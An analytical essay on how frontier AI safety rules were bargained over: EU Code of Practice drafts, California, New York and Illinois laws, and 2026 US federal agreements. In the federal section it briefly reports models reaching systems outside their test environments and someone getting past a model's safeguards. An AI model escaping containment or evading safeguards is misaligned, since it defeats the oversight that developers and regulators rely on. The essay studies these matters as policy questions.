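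Suppose one developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and another decides that it is too dangerous only if it can help an expert design a new one. Both tiers may be measurable, and both companies may follow their own criteria exactly, but the second could release a model that the first would have to hold back. The AI Office could object that the second company's tier is not "appropriate", a word the text also uses, but it would need its own argument about how much risk is too much.

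The first draft also required frameworks to state when a decision would need input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office. In the second, the chairs clarified that developers had to disclose whether they involved outsiders but did not have to involve them. The chairs cited the commitments companies had made in Seoul, so on this point the draft followed a text that the developers had already accepted.

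### Rival accounts of who shaped the Code

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the large developers had a structural advantage. The developers could discuss the text with the chairs in dedicated workshops, while most civil society groups and small companies attended large online meetings where they could do little more than submit questions and vote on them.

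Industry groups, by contrast, pointed out that developers were a small minority of the participants, and argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, made that argument about outside evaluation in particular.

Both descriptions of the process can be accurate, because a group can have many participants and still have little influence. An hour with the drafters probably gave a participant more influence than one of 354 survey responses. The workshops were justified, since only developers knew which tests were feasible and what they would cost. But the chairs could have held equivalent meetings for civil society from the start, and the Commission's announcements suggest that these came late.

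The chairs say that feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts shaped the final chapter, as did "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They call it the best framework of its kind in the world. That may be true, although earlier company policies were easy to improve on.

The chairs were less satisfied with the rules surrounding the Code. They had written the chapter for only about five to 15 developers, but they warned that the Act's computation threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They urged the Commission to correct this, review the Code regularly and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

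Some members of the European Parliament objected to the changes themselves. In March 2025, several who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the third draft would make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy largely voluntary, and that legislators had not agreed to this. In July, a group that included the members overseeing the Act's implementation criticised late cuts to public transparency and to the rules on assessing and reducing risk.

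The published texts support the complaint about transparency. The first draft committed developers to publishing their frameworks and model reports, with limited redactions. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This change reduced the public's access more than the regulator's, because the AI Office still receives the framework unredacted, and the model reports too unless national security law prevents it.

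### What a comparison of drafts can prove

The drafts show what changed and roughly when, and the chairs' notes often explain why. The clearest case is a clause that required developers to send the AI Office the same report they used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that company lawyers might start demanding approval before staff could research a risk. The chairs removed the clause in the second draft, citing these objections.

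This is good evidence that the comments caused the change, although the notes don't identify the respondents. The AI Office lost a simple way to check that it saw the same evidence as the company's executives.

The evidence about discrimination is much weaker. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the Code as it then stood, and a month later the list of risks was shorter. But the chairs could have made the argument from the Act's definition regardless of what Meta said. The timing is consistent with a concession to developers, a legal correction, or both.

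Comparing drafts also misses whatever the drafters conceded before they began writing, as in the invented negotiation over reporting deadlines. The first draft contained no numerical limit on risk and no requirement that the AI Office approve each release, but the text doesn't show why. A comparison can also exaggerate concessions, because drafters who expect to compromise may begin with demands they don't need and later drop them.

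The failed requests show the limits of each party's influence. Developers wanted outside evaluation to be voluntary but did not get this, which counts against the idea that they could dictate the text. Rights groups also failed to get discrimination put back on the compulsory list. Hugging Face welcomed the third draft's transparency about release decisions but objected to two of the risk categories the draft kept.

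To learn more, researchers would need records of the developers' workshops, dated submissions from each company and the versions that circulated between March and July. The chairs cut the safety commitments from 16 to 10 in those four months without publishing a draft. The US government was also pressing the Commission to abandon the Code that spring, so even a complete set of company submissions would leave out one source of pressure.

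### A standard tied to future practice

Developers choose their own limits but have less freedom over methods. Under a recital to the safety chapter, appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The requirement applies to safety frameworks, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates. The phrase comes from Article 55 of the Act, but the Act does not define it, and the chairs changed their definition during drafting.

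The second draft defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. The definition in the third draft took account of industry consensus and guidance from the AI Office. The final chapter defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best methods at a given time, and "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

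The distinction matters because developers could otherwise keep the requirement low by agreeing among themselves that existing methods were good enough. Judge Hand similarly thought that a whole trade may lag behind what care requires. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made a similar distinction in a 1978 decision on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. If a law refers to generally accepted technical rules, officials need only find out what most practitioners think, but the law lags behind new developments. Using the phrase "state of the art" instead ties the legal test to the front of technical development, so officials and courts have to enter disputes among experts.

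Suppose a signatory runs a trial with novices to test whether its model can help make biological weapons, and this was the best available method when it signed the Code. Two years later, a university group publishes a method that reliably finds dangerous abilities such trials miss. The old trial is then no longer state of the art, even though the Code's wording has not changed.

The signatory must keep its framework up to date and reassess it at least every 12 months. If a new method materially improves on the old one and undermines the case for the model's safety, the signatory must also update its report on that model. It therefore has to meet a requirement that nobody could have negotiated in 2025, because the method did not exist.

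Developers can still influence how quickly this requirement becomes stricter. Much of the research on testing frontier models happens inside their companies or depends on access they grant. A developer that invents an expensive test may hesitate to publish it, since the test could become an obligation for itself as well as its rivals. But it may be eager to publish if it can afford the test and its rivals can't. Public institutes and universities can also advance the state of the art in testing if they have good enough access to the models.

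Better methods would not settle the acceptable level of risk, which would still depend on the developer's own criteria.

### Who signed, and why signatures mattered

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms whose models probably fall outside the safety chapter, so they probably took on few obligations by signing that chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

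xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. It now has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. Because the Code has separate chapters, the company's objection to one did not cost the EU its signature on another.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Kaplan said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. If the chairs shortened the list of risks partly to win Meta over, they did not succeed.

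Developers had leverage because the Code was voluntary. Signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork, while other companies must prove compliance on their own. If most leading developers had refused to sign, the AI Office would have had to assess a different set of methods for each one, with a staff the chairs already considered too small.

Suppose that proving compliance without the Code would cost three developers 10, 8 and 5 units. If following the Code costs each of them 7, the first two will sign. To get all three to sign, the drafters must reduce that cost to 5. The developer with the cheapest alternative therefore has the most influence. Outsiders cannot easily check these costs, so the other two developers have reason to claim that their alternatives are just as cheap.

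Developers' leverage was limited because Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if the Code was not ready by August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate, and developers might not have preferred those rules. Refusing to sign also did not remove a developer's duties under the Act. Meta, which refused, still has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of any model the Act covers, and the AI Office can ask it to explain how it does so.

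## How American state laws were amended into their final form

Developers cannot refuse a state law the way Meta could refuse to sign the European code, so they have to win concessions while legislators are still rewriting the text. Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, and committee staff often explain the changes, so outsiders can follow this bargaining more closely than most negotiations.

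### One veto and three similar laws

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records amendments as late as 22 August, six days before the Assembly passed the bill. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener presented the bill as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. It would have gone well beyond those commitments by creating a state Board of Frontier Models, requiring outside audits and forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

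Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored smaller models and applied strict rules to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, and he asked for an approach based on evidence.

Wiener returned in January 2025 with SB 53, which at first covered whistleblowers and public computing. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May. In July Wiener added safety duties for developers, which an Assembly committee strengthened on 16 July. By 5 September legislators had cut the bill back so far that the committee had to hear it again, as the chair explains in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

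New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* noted that Governor Kathy Hochul could negotiate changes to the bill's wording in exchange for her signature. She signed it in December on condition that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 in May 2026, by Airia's count, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

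The table follows four provisions through these texts.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE (New York, 2025–26) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | 16 July: disclose whether it can; 5 September: nothing | None | None |
| Third-party audit | Required | 8 July: none; 16 July: yearly from 2030; 5 September: none | In an early version; gone from the final law | Yearly from January 2028 |
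| Catastrophe | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | 8 July: more than 100 people killed or seriously injured; 16 July: more than 50; $1 billion in damage throughout | June 2025: 100 people; 2026 amendments: 50; $1 billion throughout | 50 people or $1 billion |
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 8 July: over 10²⁶ operations; 16 July: also $100 million in yearly revenue; 5 September: $500 million for the main duties | Early version: as in SB 1047, plus some cheaper models; 2026 amendments: as in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

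### An expert review between two rounds of bargaining

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders to prepare what became the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025, took comments and issued the final version on 17 June. Bengio and Anderljung, who were working on the European code, reviewed the draft. The report took no position on any bill, but Wiener drew heavily on it when he expanded SB 53 three weeks later. Legislators also cited it in the findings of the final law, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows.

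| What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publication of safety practices and tests before release | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | The same, but mostly for incidents that have already injured someone |
| Considering whistleblower protection even where no law has been broken | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors |
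| Risk assessment by third parties | Disclosure of whether the developer used any |
| Thresholds that the state can revise as AI changes | Yearly advice to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change them |
| No generic thresholds based on a developer's size | A threshold of $500 million in revenue |

The legislature adopted the recommendations on disclosure most fully. It rejected or reduced those that would have let an outsider check a developer's work or let an official change the scope of the law. The July text gave the attorney general power to redefine which developers it covered. In September the legislature replaced this power with advice from the state's technology department.

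All sides cited the report in their arguments. The Secure AI Project, a safety group that co-sponsored SB 53, called it the foundation of the bill. The trade associations California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association quoted its warning about size thresholds and asked legislators to follow it more closely. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 carried out the report's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure. By then the bill no longer required an audit, so most of the verification would depend on people reading the developer's own disclosures.

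An expert review can therefore influence a negotiation without deciding its outcome. The review gave legislators a common list of measures and made it hard to defend a bill without incident reporting. But each party quoted the parts that suited it, and legislators could still drop the less popular recommendations from the text.

### The shutdown requirement

Under SB 1047, developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely before they could start training it. CSIS calls this one of the bill's most controversial provisions and reports that it went well beyond anything European legislators considered. One technical objection was that a developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers.

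In 2025, the Assembly committee avoided the problem with published weights. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, explained that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down models they still controlled. Even this disclosure requirement was gone by September. Published weights cannot explain its removal, because the July text already exempted them.

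By then few parties seem to have still been defending the shutdown clause, or acting as its "watchdog" in Lindblom's terms. The Secure AI Project praised SB 53 for not prescribing technical standards, and Anthropic contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Newsom's published objections to SB 1047 concerned its scope and the evidence behind it, not the shutdown clause.

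### From 100 people to 50

The July amendments halved the number of victims that makes an event a catastrophe. The committee's analysis explains the other main changes at length but gives no reason for this one, which appears only in the amended text, after a heading about "clarifying" changes. Neither the Secure AI Project's letter nor the trade associations' asked for it. HSE's criterion for large accidents also uses 50 deaths, but the committee's staff did not cite it. (The American figure is easier to reach, since it includes serious injuries.)

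New York, Illinois and the drafters of a Massachusetts bill then adopted 50 as well. California had changed the figure without explanation, but within a year it was an existing rule that other legislators could copy.

Lowering the number made the definition broader, but less visible changes between July and September made it narrower. The July text counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law counts only harm from a single incident. If someone used a model to carry out three chemical attacks a month apart, each seriously injuring 20 people, the 60 injuries could count together under the July text. Under the final law, each attack would probably be a separate incident, well below the threshold.

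The change for cyberattacks was larger. In July the bill covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The law as passed covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs each step of an attack on a power grid and uses a model to find the weak points, the harm falls outside this category, however many people die. Taken alone, the change from 100 to 50 wrongly suggests that the law became stricter.

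One of the new exceptions has a clearer basis in the expert review. It excludes risks from information that people could already get elsewhere in much the same form. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended focusing on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already made possible.

### Which developers the laws cover

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the most expensive models. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties to fewer companies, yet he signed it, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him calling it a blueprint for other states. His objection to scope therefore cannot have been decisive by itself. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more, as he had also objected to SB 1047's burden in his veto message.

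The revenue test came from Anthropic, a developer, which proposed a $100 million threshold in July 2025 as part of a model for legislation. The committee adopted that figure nine days later to spare small companies, and by September it had risen to $500 million. The trade associations opposed any revenue test, arguing that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can also build powerful models. Experts agreed, but dropping the test would also have extended the law's costs to the smaller rivals of the associations' large members. As with a generalist's support for regulation, officials could not tell from the argument alone whether concern about powerful models or commercial interest mattered more.

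The September amendments also added a lower tier, so the higher figure did not simply narrow the law's scope. For example, three companies might each have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly revenue | Duties under the July amendments | Duties under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | None | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| $300 million | All | The same lighter set |
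| $2 billion | All | All |

The smallest company gained duties, while the middle one lost most of its duties. In practice, the computation threshold excludes more models than the revenue test does. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that about 15 fell between that and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

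### Seven weeks with an audit

The report called third-party risk assessment "essential", and the committee's staff noted in July that SB 53 had not acted on this. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had also written AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors and set minimum standards for their work, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

The staff supported their case by citing an audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act, but they linked to an earlier version of the bill, A6453-A. Governor Hochul signed A6453-B. CSIS reports that RAISE originally required an audit, but that the requirement was removed because of fierce opposition. The California staff may therefore have cited as precedent a requirement that New York's legislators had already dropped.

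The audit that California added would have been modest. Each year from 2030, an auditor would have checked whether a large developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that. The auditor would have needed at least one person who understood corporate compliance and one who understood AI model safety. It would not have judged whether the protocol was adequate, so a developer with weak rules could have passed.

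Commenters on the draft report had warned that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for their work. The committee responded by allowing more than four years for an auditing profession to develop.

Legislators removed the audit between then and 5 September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" and cites no new finding about auditors. The shortage of auditors was real, but legislators had known about it in July and had set the start date accordingly, so opposition explains the removal much better than new evidence does.

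### Why Illinois kept it

Eight months later Illinois passed a stronger audit requirement than the one California had abandoned. The Illinois audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, two years earlier than California had planned. The Illinois bill also sets rules for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Under California's plan, the attorney general would have received only a summary, exempt from public-records requests.

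Evidence that models had become more dangerous may have influenced the Illinois legislature. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release a month before the vote, and a legislator could reasonably have concluded that developers' own reports were no longer enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification. But Mythos did not show that there were now enough competent auditors, and a shortage of them had been the main practical objection in California.

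The developers' position had also changed. In July 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, supported independent audits as one of three core elements that every state should share. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. A company with that aim has reason to accept an audit in exchange for uniform rules. Lehane also warned against "policy creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. An audit of whether a company keeps its own promises fits within those limits.

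Illinois was also in a different bargaining position. California is home to many of the leading developers and has more to lose if they invest elsewhere. Lindblom's argument about business privilege would predict that a state with less of the industry can demand more of developers. New York doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is not the industry's main home either and still dropped its audit requirement. But New York acted when California's law was the only one in place, and its governor made matching that law a condition of signing. By 2026, Illinois could copy what two large states had already enacted and add one requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the rest of the Illinois law closely follows the California and New York laws.

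The comparison suggests that the balance of power decided whether the audit survived. California's version required less and allowed more time, so how demanding the provision was cannot explain the difference. No one had shown in the meantime that audits work, either. The strongest reason for doubt is that OpenAI published its support after the vote, so it may have been accepting a law it could no longer stop. Records of what each developer told Illinois legislators that spring would help settle this.

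### A reference to standards that hardly exist

JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that developers must explain how they comply with "industry safety standards". California's wording shows that this phrase leaves much undefined. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The July text of the bill did not include this clause.

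SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to standards, but it does not name a standard, require the developer to follow one or set a rule for conflicts between them. A developer could today cite documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework, but neither sets an acceptable level of risk. For anything more specific, it would have to rely on industry consensus, which in practice means what it and its competitors already do.

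Suppose NIST publishes a method in 2027 for testing whether a model helps novices make biological weapons. At its next yearly review, a developer would have to consider the method when describing its approach to national standards. The developer could commit to using the method or explain that it prefers its own. If it broke that commitment, the state could fine it. The clause can therefore make a voluntary standard binding, but only on a developer that chooses to adopt it.

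California's reference to industry consensus is less demanding than the European code's "state of the art" and closer to the reliance on common practice that Judge Hand rejected. SB 53 leaves courts free to follow Hand in negligence cases, but the duty it creates is less strict than the standard he applied.

Legislators have looked for better standards to cite. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, if that document is at least as strict. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have let developers satisfy one of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code or by making an agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's published text. A later California bill would create a commission on AI standards and safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on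 Privacy and Consumer Protection. All three measures depend on somebody else to write the missing content, if it has not been written already.

### Whether the amendments improved the laws

The best argument for the amendments is that they produced laws. SB 1047 would have done more than SB 53, but it was vetoed. The amendments to SB 53 also strengthened one requirement, even as they narrowed the bill overall. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol. The final text also requires them to "comply with" it, and lets the state fine them if they do not.

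Some of the cuts also removed problems. An audit by unqualified people could falsely reassure the public, and detailed reports on a model's weaknesses could help attackers. The July text would have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Under the final law, they send the emergency office confidential summaries, normally every three months. The public sees less, but officials get a regular report on models that nobody outside the company can test. Uniform rules across three states also leave developers more time for safety work than conflicting rules would.

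The first argument against the amendments is that they weakened the penalties. For a first offence, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, which is $10 million for the cheapest model it covered. In July 2025, SB 53 still had a maximum of $10 million for the worst repeated violations. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. The trade associations called even this excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The July text had addressed that concern by limiting fines for minor unknowing violations to $10,000 and allowing 30 days to correct a first one. Legislators could have kept the low limit for minor violations without cutting the largest fine by 90 percent.

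The amendments to incident reporting are even harder to defend. The July version would have required developers to tell the state if someone stole a model's weights, or if a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. The final law drops the threshold requirement and requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A thief might need months to turn a stolen model into a weapon, and a warning would be useful during that time. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended incident reporting partly because it reveals near misses in other industries.

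Removing protection for contractors has a similar effect. The committee's staff pointed out that outside testers and auditors would lose protection, although they are among the few non-employees who see what a developer has not published.

Developers understandably wanted fewer reports, since each one takes time and may leak. But the expert review had identified their private knowledge as the problem disclosure was meant to solve, and several of the September cuts left that knowledge undisclosed.

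## Agreements between the US government and developers without a statute

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, but Congress has not. The federal government has relied on public promises by developers, early access to their models and, in June 2026, export controls on two models. Much of what officials and companies have agreed to is voluntary, and some of it is secret.

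### From public promises to early access

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises to President Biden's White House, according to The Verge's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly*. They agreed, among other things, to invest in cybersecurity and to introduce watermarks that identify AI-generated material. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The promises carried no penalty of their own.

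In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, still tests frontier models. People in the industry doubt that it has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A testing agreement also doesn't settle what should happen after a bad result. If CAISI finds that a model helps hackers, the developer still decides whether to release it.

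On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write, within 60 days, a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Companies would submit a model up to 30 days in advance. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes the order's statement that this was not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

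Stan (2026) recounts in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the administration had argued over the order for months and that an earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period. By early July officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models in the United States and abroad. The order therefore fixed a maximum length for the review but left open which models it covered and what would count as a good result.

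### The June restriction

In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which could find software vulnerabilities with little prompting, and Fable 5, a restricted version for consumers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. According to Bailey's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

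When the government acted, export controls already let it keep sensitive technology from foreigners, but it had published no standard for applying them to an AI model. Officials had not said how good at hacking a model must be before they would restrict it, so developers had no threshold to comply with in advance. Bailey noted that in mid-July the government had still not officially explained what triggered the restriction or what ended it.

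Officials may have had good evidence that they did not publish. Some suggested anonymously that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. If so, the government depended on Amazon for its knowledge of the weakness and on another company for its knowledge of the model. Bailey objects that the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been publicly available since October 2025.

Given that objection, the weakness alone cannot explain the restriction. The restriction may still have been justified, because the same trick gets an attacker more dangerous help from a more capable model. To judge the case, officials needed to know how much more an attacker could do with Fable 5 than with the older models. California's expert report had recommended measuring this marginal risk, but nobody has published a figure for it.

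Why the restriction ended is just as unclear. According to Forlini, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. If Anthropic repaired the safeguards and officials then tried the same attack without success, the restriction ended because the hazard had changed. If Anthropic accepted other terms, or customers complained strongly enough, it ended through bargaining. Comparing the results of the same attack before and after the repair would show which account is right.

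In the same few weeks that Anthropic received an order, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then released it on 9 July after working closely with officials. The government may have treated the two companies differently because their models posed different risks. OpenAI may also have agreed to the request because it had just seen Anthropic receive an order.

One restriction can make later reviews less voluntary. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit for each day that a planned review delays a release, and 4 units for each day that an order keeps customers from a model they already use. It then loses 30 units from a 30-day review and 76 from a 19-day withdrawal, which is how long Anthropic's lasted. If submitting to the review removes the danger of a withdrawal, the developer should submit whenever it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above 30/76, or about 39 percent. If the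 review takes only ten days, the threshold falls to about 13 percent.

Officials do not need to threaten anyone for this to work. Unclear reasons may even help, because a developer that cannot predict restrictions has to plan for them. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

### A framework the public cannot read

On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms travelled to Washington to review the draft framework. Forlini reported that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

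Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Publishing the tests themselves could show attackers which weaknesses testers look for, and could let developers train their models to pass. But a government can publish the rest of the framework without these risks, including which models it reviews, how long a review may take and what happens to a model that does badly.

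The secrecy also removes a safeguard that Lindblom's theory relies on. He expected watchdogs to defend neglected interests, but a consumer group cannot object to a limit it has never seen. The companies at the meeting could object to any part of the draft, and outsiders cannot tell which objections the officials accepted.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next agreement was public. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google's chief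 executive, Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made promises in 2023, did not sign.

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. The table follows the wording in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the wording leaves open |
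|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that models do not hack systems | How dangerous a model may be |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | How quickly |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | Whether the public sees the findings |
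| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Whether they must ever stop a release |

Most of this design comes from ordinary company governance, in which auditors check the work of internal control staff and report to a committee of directors. The promise to stop models from hacking is newer. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments, and Infosecurity Magazine links the promise's wording to those incidents. This discovery about the hazard probably explains the promise better than anyone's bargaining power does.

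The words "as intended" give this audit much the same limit as the audit that California dropped. If a company intends its filter to stop 60 percent of dangerous requests and the filter stops 61 percent, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended, even though 39 percent of those requests still get through.

The Joint Commitment has no enforcement mechanism. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. On this argument, developers should stay in charge because they know more about the models. But their greater knowledge could also justify giving trained inspectors more access, as Congress did for the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes.

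Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start, and Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei was more reserved, saying that AI's risks were real and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the agreement was a positive step in many ways but left some questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions.

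### Putting dates on a promise

A task force has since turned some of the general promises into tasks with deadlines. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

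Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system. Until he does, developers cannot tell from the warning when a notification is late, whereas California's reporting deadlines are much clearer.

On 3 December the task force and the signatories agreed on the first dates for the Joint Commitment. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives two deadlines:

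- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Its board committee should also aim to meet by then to review compliance.

The auditor may therefore be in place a month before the standards it is supposed to check. The standards are also each company's own, so six auditors may check companies against six different sets of rules. Banks had the same arrangement when each measured its own risk, except that they also had to meet a fixed 8 percent capital ratio.

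### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A common standard would have to come from elsewhere, and three of the signatories have been planning a body to write one. The idea became public in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under federal oversight.

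TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Hassabis's version. Developers would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities up to 30 days before release. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day or so. Amodei agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the FAA, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

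Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for cooperation on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September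 they were planning to go ahead with a safety group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight.

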